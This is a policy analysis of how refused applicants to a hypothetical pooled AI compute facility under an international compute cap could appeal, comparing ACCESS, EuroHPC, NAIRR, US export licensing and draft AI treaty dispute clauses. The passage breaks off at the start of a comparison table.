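# Appeals and due process for applicants denied pooled AI compute

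## A refused application and what due process would require

Training an AI system takes computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip carries out, and large training runs use so many that the totals are written as powers of ten. A compute cap is an agreed limit on either the operations used in one training run or the chips a state or firm may hold. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements around such a cap, partly because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors have some chance of finding and counting the chips.

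Under a cap, universities, health services and smaller states would still want to train models that worry nobody, and some of this work needs more chips than the agreement would let them keep. One possible answer is a pooled facility, an international computing centre that states share and that runs approved AI work under the cap. An applicant would submit a workload, meaning a specific job with its code, data, model, size and purpose. The facility's staff would review the applicant and the job, then make a screening decision: admit, admit with conditions, or refuse. They will sometimes get this wrong, and a refused applicant will want somebody else to review the decision. It is hard to decide who that should be, and how much to tell the applicant about the reasons, when the job may have been refused because it could help somebody make a weapon.

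### What exists so far

No pooled facility of this kind exists as of late November 2026, and there is no sign that states have agreed on a compute cap for one to work under. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical means, described international proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and diplomats have not got much further since. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Berliner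 Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding, and the pools as only a proposal so far.

The drafts at least show what a cap would involve. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a plan in which states would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only there. States would also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, but people could go on using existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would rely more on the hardware, with tamper-proof limits on what a chip can compute and licences that it needs to run.

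*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four require an authority's approval before a training run starts, and one gathers the chips into monitored facilities. None of the paper's categories covers a shared centre to which outsiders could apply. This omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because the paper covers verification and enforcement measures and leaves institutional design aside. Still, it fits the general impression that people who write about caps think more about stopping dangerous runs than about who gets to do harmless ones.

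Governments already pool compute without any cap. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the US National AI Research Resource, the EU's EuroHPC supercomputing programme and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure as models, and recommends that such public facilities have transparent eligibility criteria and independent review. In *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, Whitehead (2026) reported in October that Nigeria wants African countries to combine their machines so that researchers can run work no single country could manage. Other plans would pool compute to compete in AI development. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) urges middle powers to build competitive frontier models (the most capable of their time) together, and in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) Belfield suggests a US-led partnership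 that would pay for joint infrastructure. A pooled facility under a cap would combine the shared hardware of schemes like these with the screening in the treaty drafts, so any account of how it would treat applicants is inference.

### Why a refusal would weigh more under a cap

When EuroHPC turns a research group down, the group can still rent chips by the hour from a commercial cloud, buy some of its own, or try a national centre. These options shrink under a regime like the one in *The Closing Window*, where the larger clusters all sit in monitored data centres and new chips go nowhere else. If the pooled facility is the only monitored centre that takes outside work, its refusal ends the project. The applicant could look for chips outside the regime, but the inspectors are there to catch anyone who does.

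The treaty text would determine how complete this monopoly is. The present owners might keep their data centres, under inspection, and go on selling time, so a refused applicant could try another seller. But the treaty might also require those sellers to honour the facility's refusals, as banks honour a sanctions list, leaving the applicant unable to buy elsewhere. Jobs small enough to run on a few chips would presumably fall outside these rules.

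Price already shuts most developers out of frontier training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that, on current cost trends, academic projects, open-source projects and almost all companies cannot afford them. But a cap would forbid those runs anyway. The change would affect smaller jobs, such as those using a few hundred chips for a month, which a well-funded laboratory can buy today. A laboratory that is short of money can also try to raise more, but more money would not help it overcome a prohibition.

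### Grounds for refusing, and two invented applicants

The facility could refuse an application on four grounds: who the applicant is, what the workload could produce, missing information, and lack of capacity. For an appeal, these grounds differ mainly in how openly staff could explain the refusal.

One possible ground for refusal is the applicant's identity. Staff may suspect that a university department is a front for a weapons programme, or that a company belongs to somebody under sanctions. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared already include such checks, either as identity checks on compute providers' customers or as licences for developers and users. The evidence for a suspicion will often come from a government's intelligence service, which will not want the applicant to see it.

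When an application is refused over its workload, the objection is to the job, whoever would run it. A model that designs toxins is dangerous even when a respectable chemist runs it, if only because the chemist might fail to keep it secure. Explaining such a refusal can create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because a reader could learn from a precise account of the danger how to do the job or how to disguise it next time.

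Refusals for missing information or lack of capacity are easier to explain than refusals based on identity or hazard, which are the only ones that raise the secrecy problem in full. If the applicant has not said where the training data come from, the staff can list what is missing and wait. If other users have booked the chips until March, the staff can show the queue and the priority rules. Still, a request for one very particular document may reveal what the staff screen for, and "no capacity" is a convenient reason to give an applicant whom the staff do not want to accuse.

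The first of two hypothetical applicants is a university researcher who wants to train a protein model, which learns from known proteins to predict or design others. The run needs 500 chips for four weeks, or about 2.4 million seconds. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that is about 5 × 10^23 operations. The facility refuses the job as a biological hazard.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would start monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations, which it equates with about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That assumes about 10^15 operations per second from each chip. At the researcher's more cautious rate, it would take two and a half weeks. The protein run is about fifty times larger, so at the cautious rate it would take 125 weeks on 16 chips. The researcher therefore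 cannot simply run it slowly on the department's own machines, even if that were lawful.

The other applicant is a state's health laboratory, which the facility refuses because of a suspected military link. The objection is to the laboratory itself, so its workload hardly matters. The suspicion would probably rest on something that another member state passed on in confidence, and the laboratory would have to disprove a connection that nobody has described to it. The researcher can argue about proteins, and probably knows more about this particular model than anyone at the facility. But the laboratory's government can take the matter up with other governments, while the researcher depends on whatever right to complain the facility gives to private people.

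### How many refusals would be mistaken

The case for an appeal system depends partly on how often the screen would be wrong. Nobody has run such a screen, so there are no data. The following numbers are invented only to show how the arithmetic tends to work.

Suppose the facility receives 1,000 applications and 20 of them are dangerous. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones, or 18. It also wrongly stops 5% of the other 980, or 49. The facility therefore refuses 67 applications, and 49 of those refusals (73%) are mistakes.

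| Invented example: 1,000 applications, 20 dangerous | Screen wrongly stops 5% of harmless applications | Screen wrongly stops 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applications refused | 18 | 18 |
| Dangerous applications admitted | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless applications refused | 49 | about 10 |
| All refusals | 67 | about 28 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 73% | 35% |

The screen in the middle column decides 949 of the 1,000 applications correctly, yet most of its refusals are wrong. This happens because the base rate, the share of applications that are dangerous, is low. A modest error rate applied to 980 harmless jobs produces more false alarms than there are dangerous jobs to find. If a share *p* of applications is dangerous, and the screen catches a share *s* of those and wrongly stops a share *f* of the rest, then the mistaken share of refusals is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*).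 This share depends heavily on *p*. With 100 dangerous applications instead of 20, the 5% screen would make 45 wrong refusals and 90 right ones, and the mistaken share would fall to a third.

So there is a decent case for reviewing refusals. However, dangerous jobs make up 2% of the applications but 27% of the refusals, or about 65% if the screen has the lower error rate. A reviewer who habitually sided with applicants would soon admit a dangerous job that the staff had rightly refused. Appeals by applicants can also correct only wrongful refusals. The reviewer will never see the two dangerous jobs that the screen missed, because an admitted applicant has no reason to appeal.

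Real mistakes would probably be spread unevenly. A screen that flags protein research too readily will keep refusing people who work on proteins, so the 49 would come largely from a few fields. Some researchers would be refused for the same bad reason every year.

### The five elements, and where they come from

Due process is the legal term for the minimum of fair procedure. For a refused applicant, it would mean notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an independent reviewer and a timely remedy.

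Notice means that the applicant learns of the decision or, better, learns beforehand that a refusal is likely and what it concerns. A facility that never replies has refused without notice. Reasons have to go beyond a label such as "biological hazard" and identify what in the protein researcher's data, model or precautions raised the concern. A chance to answer is most useful before the decision is final, when the researcher could still offer to leave out part of the training data, but without reasons the researcher can only guess what to address.

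The independent reviewer is someone who did not make the decision and does not answer to the people who did. A remedy means that this person can reverse the refusal or send it back for a fresh decision. It also has to come in time, because a two-year appeal over a four-week run is little use to a researcher whose grant ends in the spring. Work on shared resources supports similar requirements. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats pooled compute as a commons and applies the design principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One of these is that users have rapid access to low-cost, local ways of settling conflicts with officials.

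Within a state, administrative law supplies most of these protections against a ministry, but no court clearly has jurisdiction over an international facility. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) address this gap in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*. They observe that much of what international bodies do is administration, in that they decide individual cases and write detailed rules well below the level of treaty-making. A screening decision would easily fit this description. They use the term "global administrative law" for the mechanisms, principles and practices that make such bodies accountable, in particular by holding them to standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and by providing effective review.

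In 2005, international bodies varied in the procedural protection they gave to those affected by their decisions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let even non-member states comment before it put them on its list of non-compliant jurisdictions. Anti-doping rules in sport required a written, reasoned decision against an athlete and allowed an appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The World Bank's Inspection Panel heard complaints from people affected by the Bank's projects, but could only report and recommend. People whose assets the UN Security Council had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism had no procedural rights of their own and had to rely on their governments. The Council later added an Ombudsperson for one of its sanctions lists.

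Kingsbury and colleagues call global administrative law embryonic, describe the international practice of giving reasons as relatively thin, and leave open how far a right of review extends. They also note that national law commonly lowers its standards where security is at stake, and they call for careful thought before anyone copies that exception at the global level. A compute facility would fall within that exception. The drafters of its charter could therefore use global administrative law as a model, but little in it would bind them.

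One practical reason to follow the pattern anyway is that it helps protect an organisation's immunity. International organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts, and a facility that states set up by treaty probably would be too. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), which Kingsbury and colleagues discuss, workers complained that German courts would not hear their employment claim against the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the immunity, but only after weighing whether the workers had other ways to pursue the claim. This puts pressure on organisations to have a decent internal procedure, since their immunity is easier to attack without one.

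### Privilege or right

The obvious objection is that access to the facility is a privilege, since nobody has a right to run jobs on computers that a group of states has paid for. Research councils reject grant proposals all the time without holding hearings, and most people accept this. On this view, a refused applicant can expect a polite letter and perhaps an invitation to reapply next year. The objection is also practical, because hearings take skilled staff away from screening, and the 18 applicants whom the facility was right to refuse learn something from every explanation.

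The comparison with grants, however, leaves out the cap. When a research council rejects a proposal, the applicant can still do the work with other money. Before the agreement, anybody with the funds could rent 500 chips for a month. The cap removes that freedom and lets one body restore it case by case. A refusal from that body looks much more like the denial of a licence than a failed grant application, and because the law has made it the only supplier, it owes more to the people it turns away.

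Kingsbury and colleagues give this reply some support. They count "denials of required licensing approvals" among the decisions that infringe individual rights and generally call for a prior hearing, specific reasons and the possibility of independent review. On the rights-based view they describe, this holds whether the body interfering is national or international. The comparison with compute depends on the word "required". They were not writing about computing or monopoly suppliers, so extending the point from a licence to a place in a shared facility is an inference, though it seems a short one.

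The reply supports an applicant's claim to a procedure, but not to chips. It is weaker if other lawful sellers remain, and it requires very little where the chips are all in use, since a published queue would answer most complaints. Kingsbury and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument from individual rights assumes that liberal values take priority. Some of the states that a compute agreement would most need do not share that assumption. Arms control is the closest analogue to a compute cap, and Kingsbury and colleagues describe it as a field where states agree on limited matters and leave the rest to each state.

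Another of their justifications may work better for such states. Administrative law also lets those who set up an institution check that its officials follow the rules. A government that cares nothing for the protein researcher may still want to know whether the facility's staff apply the admission criteria as written, and appeals let it find out with little effort. This argument supports compliance review, which asks whether the institution followed its own rules. It does not obviously support merits review, in which the reviewer asks whether the decision was right and can replace it.

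The health laboratory has a further argument. A state that gave up its own large clusters in return for a place in the pool will consider that place owed to it. If the treaty promises access on stated conditions, the state can demand a check on whether the staff applied them. The researcher made no such trade, and would have to rely on the argument that access resembles a licence or find a government willing to take up the case.

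## How refusals of computing and AI access are contested today

Shared computing centres already turn researchers away, either because the machines are oversubscribed or because reviewers doubt the plan. These refusals don't result from a cap, but the centres' procedures are the closest existing model for how a pooled facility could handle admissions, and the US government has recently added security exclusions to them. Export licensing is a closer model for security refusals, since officials refuse individual transactions for reasons they may not want to explain.

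### ACCESS

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers time on supercomputers at American universities and research centres. Its allocation policies require closer review of larger requests. The smallest requests need only an abstract, and the next size up needs a one-page description. The third size needs three to five pages, which members of a committee of volunteer experts review. Applicants for these three sizes usually get an answer within two weeks. The largest requests go to the full committee, which meets twice a year, discusses each proposal and recommends an amount. The applicant receives the committee's written reviews.

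When the committee judges a large request, it ignores how much machine time is free. If its recommendations add up to more than the machines can supply, a formula cuts the large allocations more than the small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. A pooled facility could usefully separate review from capacity in the same way. If reviewers had to record their view of a workload before anyone looked at the queue, staff would find it harder to give "no capacity" as the reason for a refusal based on suspicion.

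An applicant has four weeks from the notice of the result to appeal the committee's decision. The applicant can supply information that the reviewers asked for, or argue that the reviews and the reduced allocation were wrong or unfair. An appeal cannot reverse a rejection. A researcher who asked for 300,000 hours and received 100,000 can therefore argue for more, but one who received nothing has to revise the proposal and wait for the next submission period, which may be six months away. This rule makes some sense where the usual fault is a weak plan, because rewriting the proposal would help more than arguing about the old one. It would make much less sense for the protein researcher, whose run the facility refused as a biological hazard and who may have nothing to rewrite.

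Where possible, the committee members who reviewed the original request also hear the appeal. They should respond within two weeks. The Allocations Coordinator, a staff member, then decides whether to increase the allocation, but can do so only if at least one reviewer is in favour. If the formula caused the cut, the appeal may have to wait for the committee's next meeting. The procedure is quick, and reviewers who already know the proposal can easily correct a misreading of it. However, it has no independent reviewer, so it offers little to an applicant who thinks the reviewers are prejudiced against the whole field.

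Researchers can also be refused computing time after they receive an award. For all but the largest projects, ACCESS awards credits, which the researcher must exchange for time on a particular machine. The centre that runs the machine can decline the exchange, for instance because the work does not suit the hardware or the machine is busy. The appeal procedure covers only the committee's decisions, and the policies provide no way to contest a centre's refusal. A pooled facility with machines in several countries could have the same gap if each host state kept some control over what ran on its territory.

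### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a partnership of the EU, European states and private members that acquires supercomputers and shares out time on them. Its AI Factories are centres built around machines suited to AI. EuroHPC's *FAQs AI Factories* explains that companies and scientists apply for computing time under different rules and that the time is free.

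Small requests get a technical check and large ones get peer review, and the waits differ greatly. The figures below come from three EuroHPC JU sources: *Playground Access AI Factories*, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Those for the two largest kinds of request come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

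| EuroHPC access route | Basis of the decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Eligibility and technical check | At most 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (up to 50,000 GPU hours) | First come, first served | 4 working days |
| AI for Science | Technical review and peer review | Access within a month of the cut-off date |
| Regular | Technical feasibility and peer review | 4 months after the cut-off date |
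| Extreme Scale | Technical feasibility and peer review | 6 months after the cut-off date |

The protein researcher, who works at a university, would go through peer review, because the Fast Lane is for small companies and startups. Using 500 chips for four weeks would also take 336,000 chip hours, nearly seven times the Fast Lane limit. Under Regular access, scientific experts evaluate the proposals and the governing board approves the selection, as it did for the twelfth round in a 2026 decision that EuroHPC JU published. The AIF Industrial Innovation Group makes the selection for the industrial routes, according to a presentation hosted by the Publications Office of the European Union.

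These descriptions explain how to get access much more clearly than how to contest a refusal. The AI for Science page lists the criteria and dates but no appeal route, and refers applicants to the call documents for detailed rules. The AI Factories questions and answers do not mention appeals either, and refer applicants to the Terms of Reference and the Access Policy.

The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026) shows in more detail how EuroHPC handles a challenge, although the case concerns a refused grant rather than machine time. In April 2022 a consortium of 11 members applied for money to develop biomedical software for the largest supercomputers. EuroHPC rejected the application that August and enclosed an evaluation report with the scores and the evaluators' comments. The proposal scored 2.5, 3 and 2.5 out of 5 on the three criteria, for a total of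 8. It needed at least 3 on each criterion and 10 overall.

The consortium asked for an internal review in September 2022, alleging factual errors, manifest errors of assessment and inadequate reasons. It had also asked for all the documents EuroHPC held on the competition. EuroHPC at first refused, citing its decision-making process and commercial interests, but in October it released some of them, including edited versions of the rival proposals' evaluations. After reading these, the consortium added a complaint of unequal treatment, which it could hardly have made without seeing how the evaluators had treated the others. EuroHPC rejected the request for review in April 2023, almost seven months after receiving it. A review at that pace would take longer than an AI for Science allocation, which lasts six months.

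The internal review was also narrow. It rests on Article 30 of the regulation that governs Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. EIT Manufacturing, another body that applies this article, limits such a review to whether the evaluators followed the procedure and excludes the merits of the proposal (*Appeal and redress procedure*, 2022). An applicant who thinks the experts misjudged the science has to present the mistake as a breach of procedure or go to court.

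Three of the 11 consortium members challenged the refusal in the EU General Court. EuroHPC objected that it had dealt only with the consortium's coordinator, which had not joined the case, and that a small minority should not be able to reopen a decision the others accepted. The court rejected both arguments. Because the consortium had no legal personality, the court treated each member as an addressee of the refusal, and an EU treaty provision lets any person challenge an act addressed to them. An annulment would benefit all 11 members. The provision is not limited to grants, so it would probably also cover a refusal of computing time, though the case did not decide this.

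Large computing projects are usually joint, so a pooled facility would face the same question of who can appeal a refusal. If only the lead applicant could, a university that depends on its government's goodwill might drop the case and leave its foreign partners with no way to appeal. If any partner could, the facility might have to defend a refusal that most of the team had accepted. The court accepted the second risk, in a judgment that came nearly three and a half years after the refusal.

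### The National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has operated as a pilot since 2024, combining government-funded machines with computing and AI services that companies contribute. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of slides for applicants, describes the procedure. At least two reviewers assess each full proposal, in batches about once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the selected projects to resources, and may change the amount or the machine. Successful applicants hear within three months, while applicants for small trial projects get an answer in two weeks.

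The reviewers assess whether the project fits the programme's priorities, whether the team is ready and competent, and whether it has justified the amount it requests. The slides cover common reasons for rejection at length, such as arithmetic errors in the resource estimate, but do not describe a way to appeal. In practice, a rejected applicant can correct the errors and reapply, because the programme accepts proposals at any time.

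NSF treats applicants for its research grants more formally. Under *Chapter IV* of its guide to proposals and awards, a researcher whose proposal is declined receives an explanation and copies of the reviews, and can ask the responsible officer or division director for more if the explanation is unsatisfactory. A computing programme could easily adopt this practice, and NAIRR has an obvious opportunity to do so with the new operations centre that NSF announced in September 2026. The centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, will run the NAIRR portal and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

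The matching committee may be the more awkward precedent for a pooled facility. Providers need a say in what runs on their machines, and NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded resources hide their proposals from the other partners. In an international facility, the providers would be states, some of them rivals of the applicant's state. The health laboratory would reasonably want to know whether the government that raised the suspicion of a military link also sat on the committee.

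### Exclusion by association

In autumn 2025 the American programmes began to exclude people because of their ties to organisations. On 24 September, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) first required users to have an institutional email address that matched their stated affiliation. On 30 September NSF instructed the centres whose machines it funds to immediately deny access to "individuals associated with" four US government lists. ACCESS (2025) told its users the next day, in a notice that also covered state sponsors of terrorism.

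The four lists serve different purposes. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies, universities and others to which exports need a special licence. Executive Order 14032 restricts American investment in certain Chinese companies with military or surveillance ties. The Defense Department publishes the other two lists. One names Chinese military companies, and the other, published under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, names foreign research institutions that the department considers a threat to American research. The July 2026 edition of the Section 1286 list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Thomson Reuters' *United States issues updated Section 1286 list of foreign institutions* (2026).

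The restriction had an immediate but small effect. ACCESS's *2025-09-30* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of its executive council, records that the programme had removed eight users because of their affiliations with institutions on the Entity List. The managers also agreed to block any others they found as soon as possible. ACCESS terminated the accounts of people with a restricted association, but for those who only lacked an institution, it stopped processing new requests and left existing allocations in place.

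The ban's scope is unclear because ACCESS's policies word it in two ways. One bars foreign collaborators who are "listed", and the other bars any user "associated with" the lists. A chemist who works for a listed university but is not personally listed would seem to be allowed under the first wording and barred under the second. The eight removals suggest that the programme applies the second. The policies do not define "associated", so it is unclear whether the ban covers someone who left a listed university two years ago, holds an unpaid visiting post there, or has written a paper with one of its staff.

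ACCESS also publishes no procedure for an individual to rebut the association. If staff confuse a user with somebody else, the user could presumably write to them and get the mistake corrected, but has no right to a reply, a deadline or a second reviewer. Even sympathetic staff may have little discretion, because the instruction came from NSF and applies to the centres that run the machines. It covers equipment bought under NSF's awards, so it would still apply when a programme other than ACCESS allocates time on those machines.

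Alternatively, a listed organisation can ask the Commerce Department to remove or change its entry on the Entity List. A committee drawn from several departments decides, and removal requires a unanimous vote. An employee has no entry to remove, so the chemist would have to persuade the university to apply, wait for the departments to agree, and then ask for the account back. ACCESS can reply that it only applies the list, and the Commerce Department can reply that it never made a decision about the chemist.

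In September 2025 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS (2025) let affected affiliates request a change to the relevant entry, even though they were not on the list themselves. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) reports that the government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS at least accepted that a party restricted because of its connections needs some way to object, while NSF's instruction contained nothing similar for individuals.

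Public lists have an advantage over case-by-case suspicion. A chemist can check whether an employer is listed before applying, and staff can explain a refusal without disclosing intelligence. If a pooled facility refused a health laboratory because its parent ministry was on a published list, the laboratory would at least know what to contest. However, a list takes no account of how the compute would be used, so a chemist with a listed employer would be refused even if the project were to model the spread of a crop disease.

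ACCESS's managers did not regard science gateways (websites that let people run jobs without direct access to the hardware) as a problem under the new restriction. A pooled facility could similarly run an approved job itself for an applicant with doubtful connections and return only the results. This conditional admission might settle some disputes without anyone having to prove or disprove the connections.

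### A refused export licence

Export licensing is a better comparison for the hazard and identity cases than refusals by computing centres, because export officials refuse sales they think would be dangerous, while computing centres mostly refuse people because they lack capacity. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips from the United States often needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. The company applying for the licence receives the decision, although a refusal can also leave the foreign buyer without the computing power.

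Part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the applicant a letter within five days of deciding that it intends to deny a licence. The letter must give the reasons and their basis in statute, and explain the specific considerations behind the decision as far as national security and foreign policy allow. It also names an official with whom the applicant can discuss the case, and describes any changes to the application that might lead BIS to reconsider.

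The applicant then has 20 days to reply. A useful reply might offer a different buyer, fewer chips or inspections at the destination. If BIS changes its mind, it tells the applicant. If the applicant has heard nothing by the 45th day after the letter, the denial becomes final without further notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. An applicant who keeps waiting for an answer could therefore lose the right to appeal 90 days after the first letter.

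Under Part 756, anyone directly and adversely affected by the decision can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. The appellant must submit a full written statement of why the decision should change, and can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The Under Secretary can delegate the appeal to another official, and can consider reports and recommendations from inside the government that the appellant has not supplied. The appeal decision must be issued in writing, with reasons, within a "reasonable time", and it is final. The denial normally stays in force during the appeal.

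This is merits review, since the Under Secretary can grant what the staff refused. It is hardly independent, because the person hearing the appeal runs the bureau that made the decision. The earlier letter is probably the more useful model for a pooled facility, because officials must use it to explain what would make the application acceptable. But the national security exception is a serious weakness, because officials decide how much of the explanation to withhold, and in the health laboratory's case they could withhold nearly all of it.

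Part 756 also excludes several kinds of action from appeal. An exporter cannot appeal a regulation and must ask BIS to change the rule instead. Civil penalties and orders that bar somebody from exporting have a separate procedure. The committee's decision on a request to leave the Entity List is final, so a listed university whose request is denied cannot appeal to the Under Secretary.

The courts offer little beyond this. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies cannot use the usual route in US administrative law to ask a judge to set aside an export control decision as unreasonable or unsupported by evidence. They can still argue that officials violated the constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, tried the second argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over allegations of forced labour,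 which it denied. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington said it could hear such a claim, but only a clear departure from the statute would be enough. The court thought the company was unlikely to show this and declined to suspend the listing.

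## Dispute clauses in draft AI agreements and the nuclear fuel bank

Export licensing and the existing computing programmes rest on national or EU law. Under a compute cap, the power to refuse would come from a treaty, so the treaty would have to specify who may object to a refusal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a good draft to examine because Scher and colleagues wrote out every article and explained which older treaties they borrowed from. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the states that join.

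### Who could stop a training run

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations.

The protein run, at about 5 × 10^23 operations, would need approval if the researcher trained a new model from scratch. If the researcher started from an existing protein model, the same run would be illegal because it would use five times the post-training limit. The run could therefore be ruled out because of its starting point, before anyone looked at the biology.

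A government would apply on the researcher's behalf. It would report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, and supply the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. Either side could withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft does not require it to give reasons. The technical body could also deny a run if it gets too little access to the data, or pause one later if the model shows worrying abilities.

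Two vetoes catch more dangerous jobs than one, but they also block more harmless ones. In the invented example of 1,000 applications, one screen caught 18 of the 20 dangerous jobs and wrongly stopped 49 harmless ones. Two inspectors with the same error rates and independent mistakes would catch nearly all 20 but wrongly stop about 96. The share of refusals that are mistaken would rise from 73% to 83%.

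Exemptions might spare the researcher some of this. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can exempt activities such as medical technology, but the agreement's Executive Council can veto an exemption. An exemption can create a presumption of approval for runs between the two main thresholds. An inspector would then presumably need some reason to refuse, but the draft names nobody the researcher could complain to if the inspector gave none.

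### Article XI, step by step

Only a state that has joined the agreement can start the dispute procedure in Article XI. It can raise any concern about how the agreement works in practice, including a possible violation by another state. It notifies that state and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.

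If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to rule on it, and can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council shares any relevant information it holds and can ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a solution. The Director-General receives the first notice but has no part in the decision.

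If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

This procedure would handle refusals badly. Suppose an American inspector withholds approval from the health laboratory. The laboratory's government can complain to Washington and should receive an explanation within five days, compared with the seven months EuroHPC took for its internal review. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaint goes to a Council on which the United States holds one of two seats. Because the Council acts by consensus, Washington could block a finding against itself. At the WTO, by contrast, a ruling in a dispute between states stands unless every member rejects it.

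A refusal by the technical body fits even less well, because there is no other state to notify. The government could argue that its concern is about the agreement in general and go directly to the Council, but the draft does not set out that step. Winning might not help either, because the listed measures all restrict somebody and none would order an inspector to let the run go ahead.

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because they hoped states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action against a suspected cheat. That purpose probably explains the lack of an appeal for applicants more than any belief that applicants should not have one.

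The draft gives a private researcher or firm no route of its own for contesting a refusal. Article VIII comes closest, by letting researchers and organisations ask the technical body to clarify or change the limits on restricted research. That could help later applicants, but it does not reopen a decision. An American exporter, by contrast, can both request a rule change and appeal a licence denial. The draft also lets individuals report violations in confidence and protects them from retaliation, but an inspector who withholds approval for a bad reason has probably not committed a violation. The draft requires inspectors to check that the training code uses only approved techniques, but it does not limit their reasons for withholding approval.

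When delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This provision would be worth copying for urgent refusals at a pooled facility. If staff refused the health laboratory because of another government's tip, the refusal would expire after a month unless somebody produced enough evidence to confirm it.

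### What the draft left out of its model

Scher and colleagues based Article XI on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans those weapons. Article IX of the Convention gives a state ten days to answer another's request for clarification, which the draft cuts to five. Article XII gives the conference of all member states powers over penalties, including sanctions, and over the referral of grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, whereas the AI draft would leave these decisions to two governments. The commentary on the draft wrongly attributes the Convention's powers to its Executive Council.

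Article XIV of the Convention covers disputes between member states and disputes between a member state and the organisation. The second category matters most for a pooled facility, because the organisation's own staff would be the ones refusing applications. The AI draft has no equivalent for this category. Under Article XIV, the parties can negotiate, choose another peaceful method or, if both consent, go to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears cases between states. The Council can offer to mediate and recommend a time limit.

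The draft's Article XI does not mention the court. Scher and colleagues mention it only in the commentary, when they describe the Convention, so the states in a dispute would have to agree separately to go there. Even under the Convention, the court would be of limited use against a refusal. Only states can be parties to its cases, so the protein researcher could not bring one and a government could not sue the organisation there. The organisation could ask for an advisory opinion with the General Assembly's permission, but a refused state cannot insist on one.

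The voting rules also differ. The Convention's Council has 41 members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the AI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees. The draft therefore shortens the Convention's deadline and keeps similar penalties, but drops the rules that let a smaller state obtain a decision or an inspection without the consent of the most powerful states.

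### The other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten leave how signatories would resolve disputes to later research, but their comparison shows who would need permission. Four of their eight proposals set thresholds, some for a run's total operations and some for the speed of the machines. The protein researcher's 500 chips would deliver about 2 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or about 5 × 10^17 at their full rated speed.

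| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Banned above | New protein model on 500 chips |
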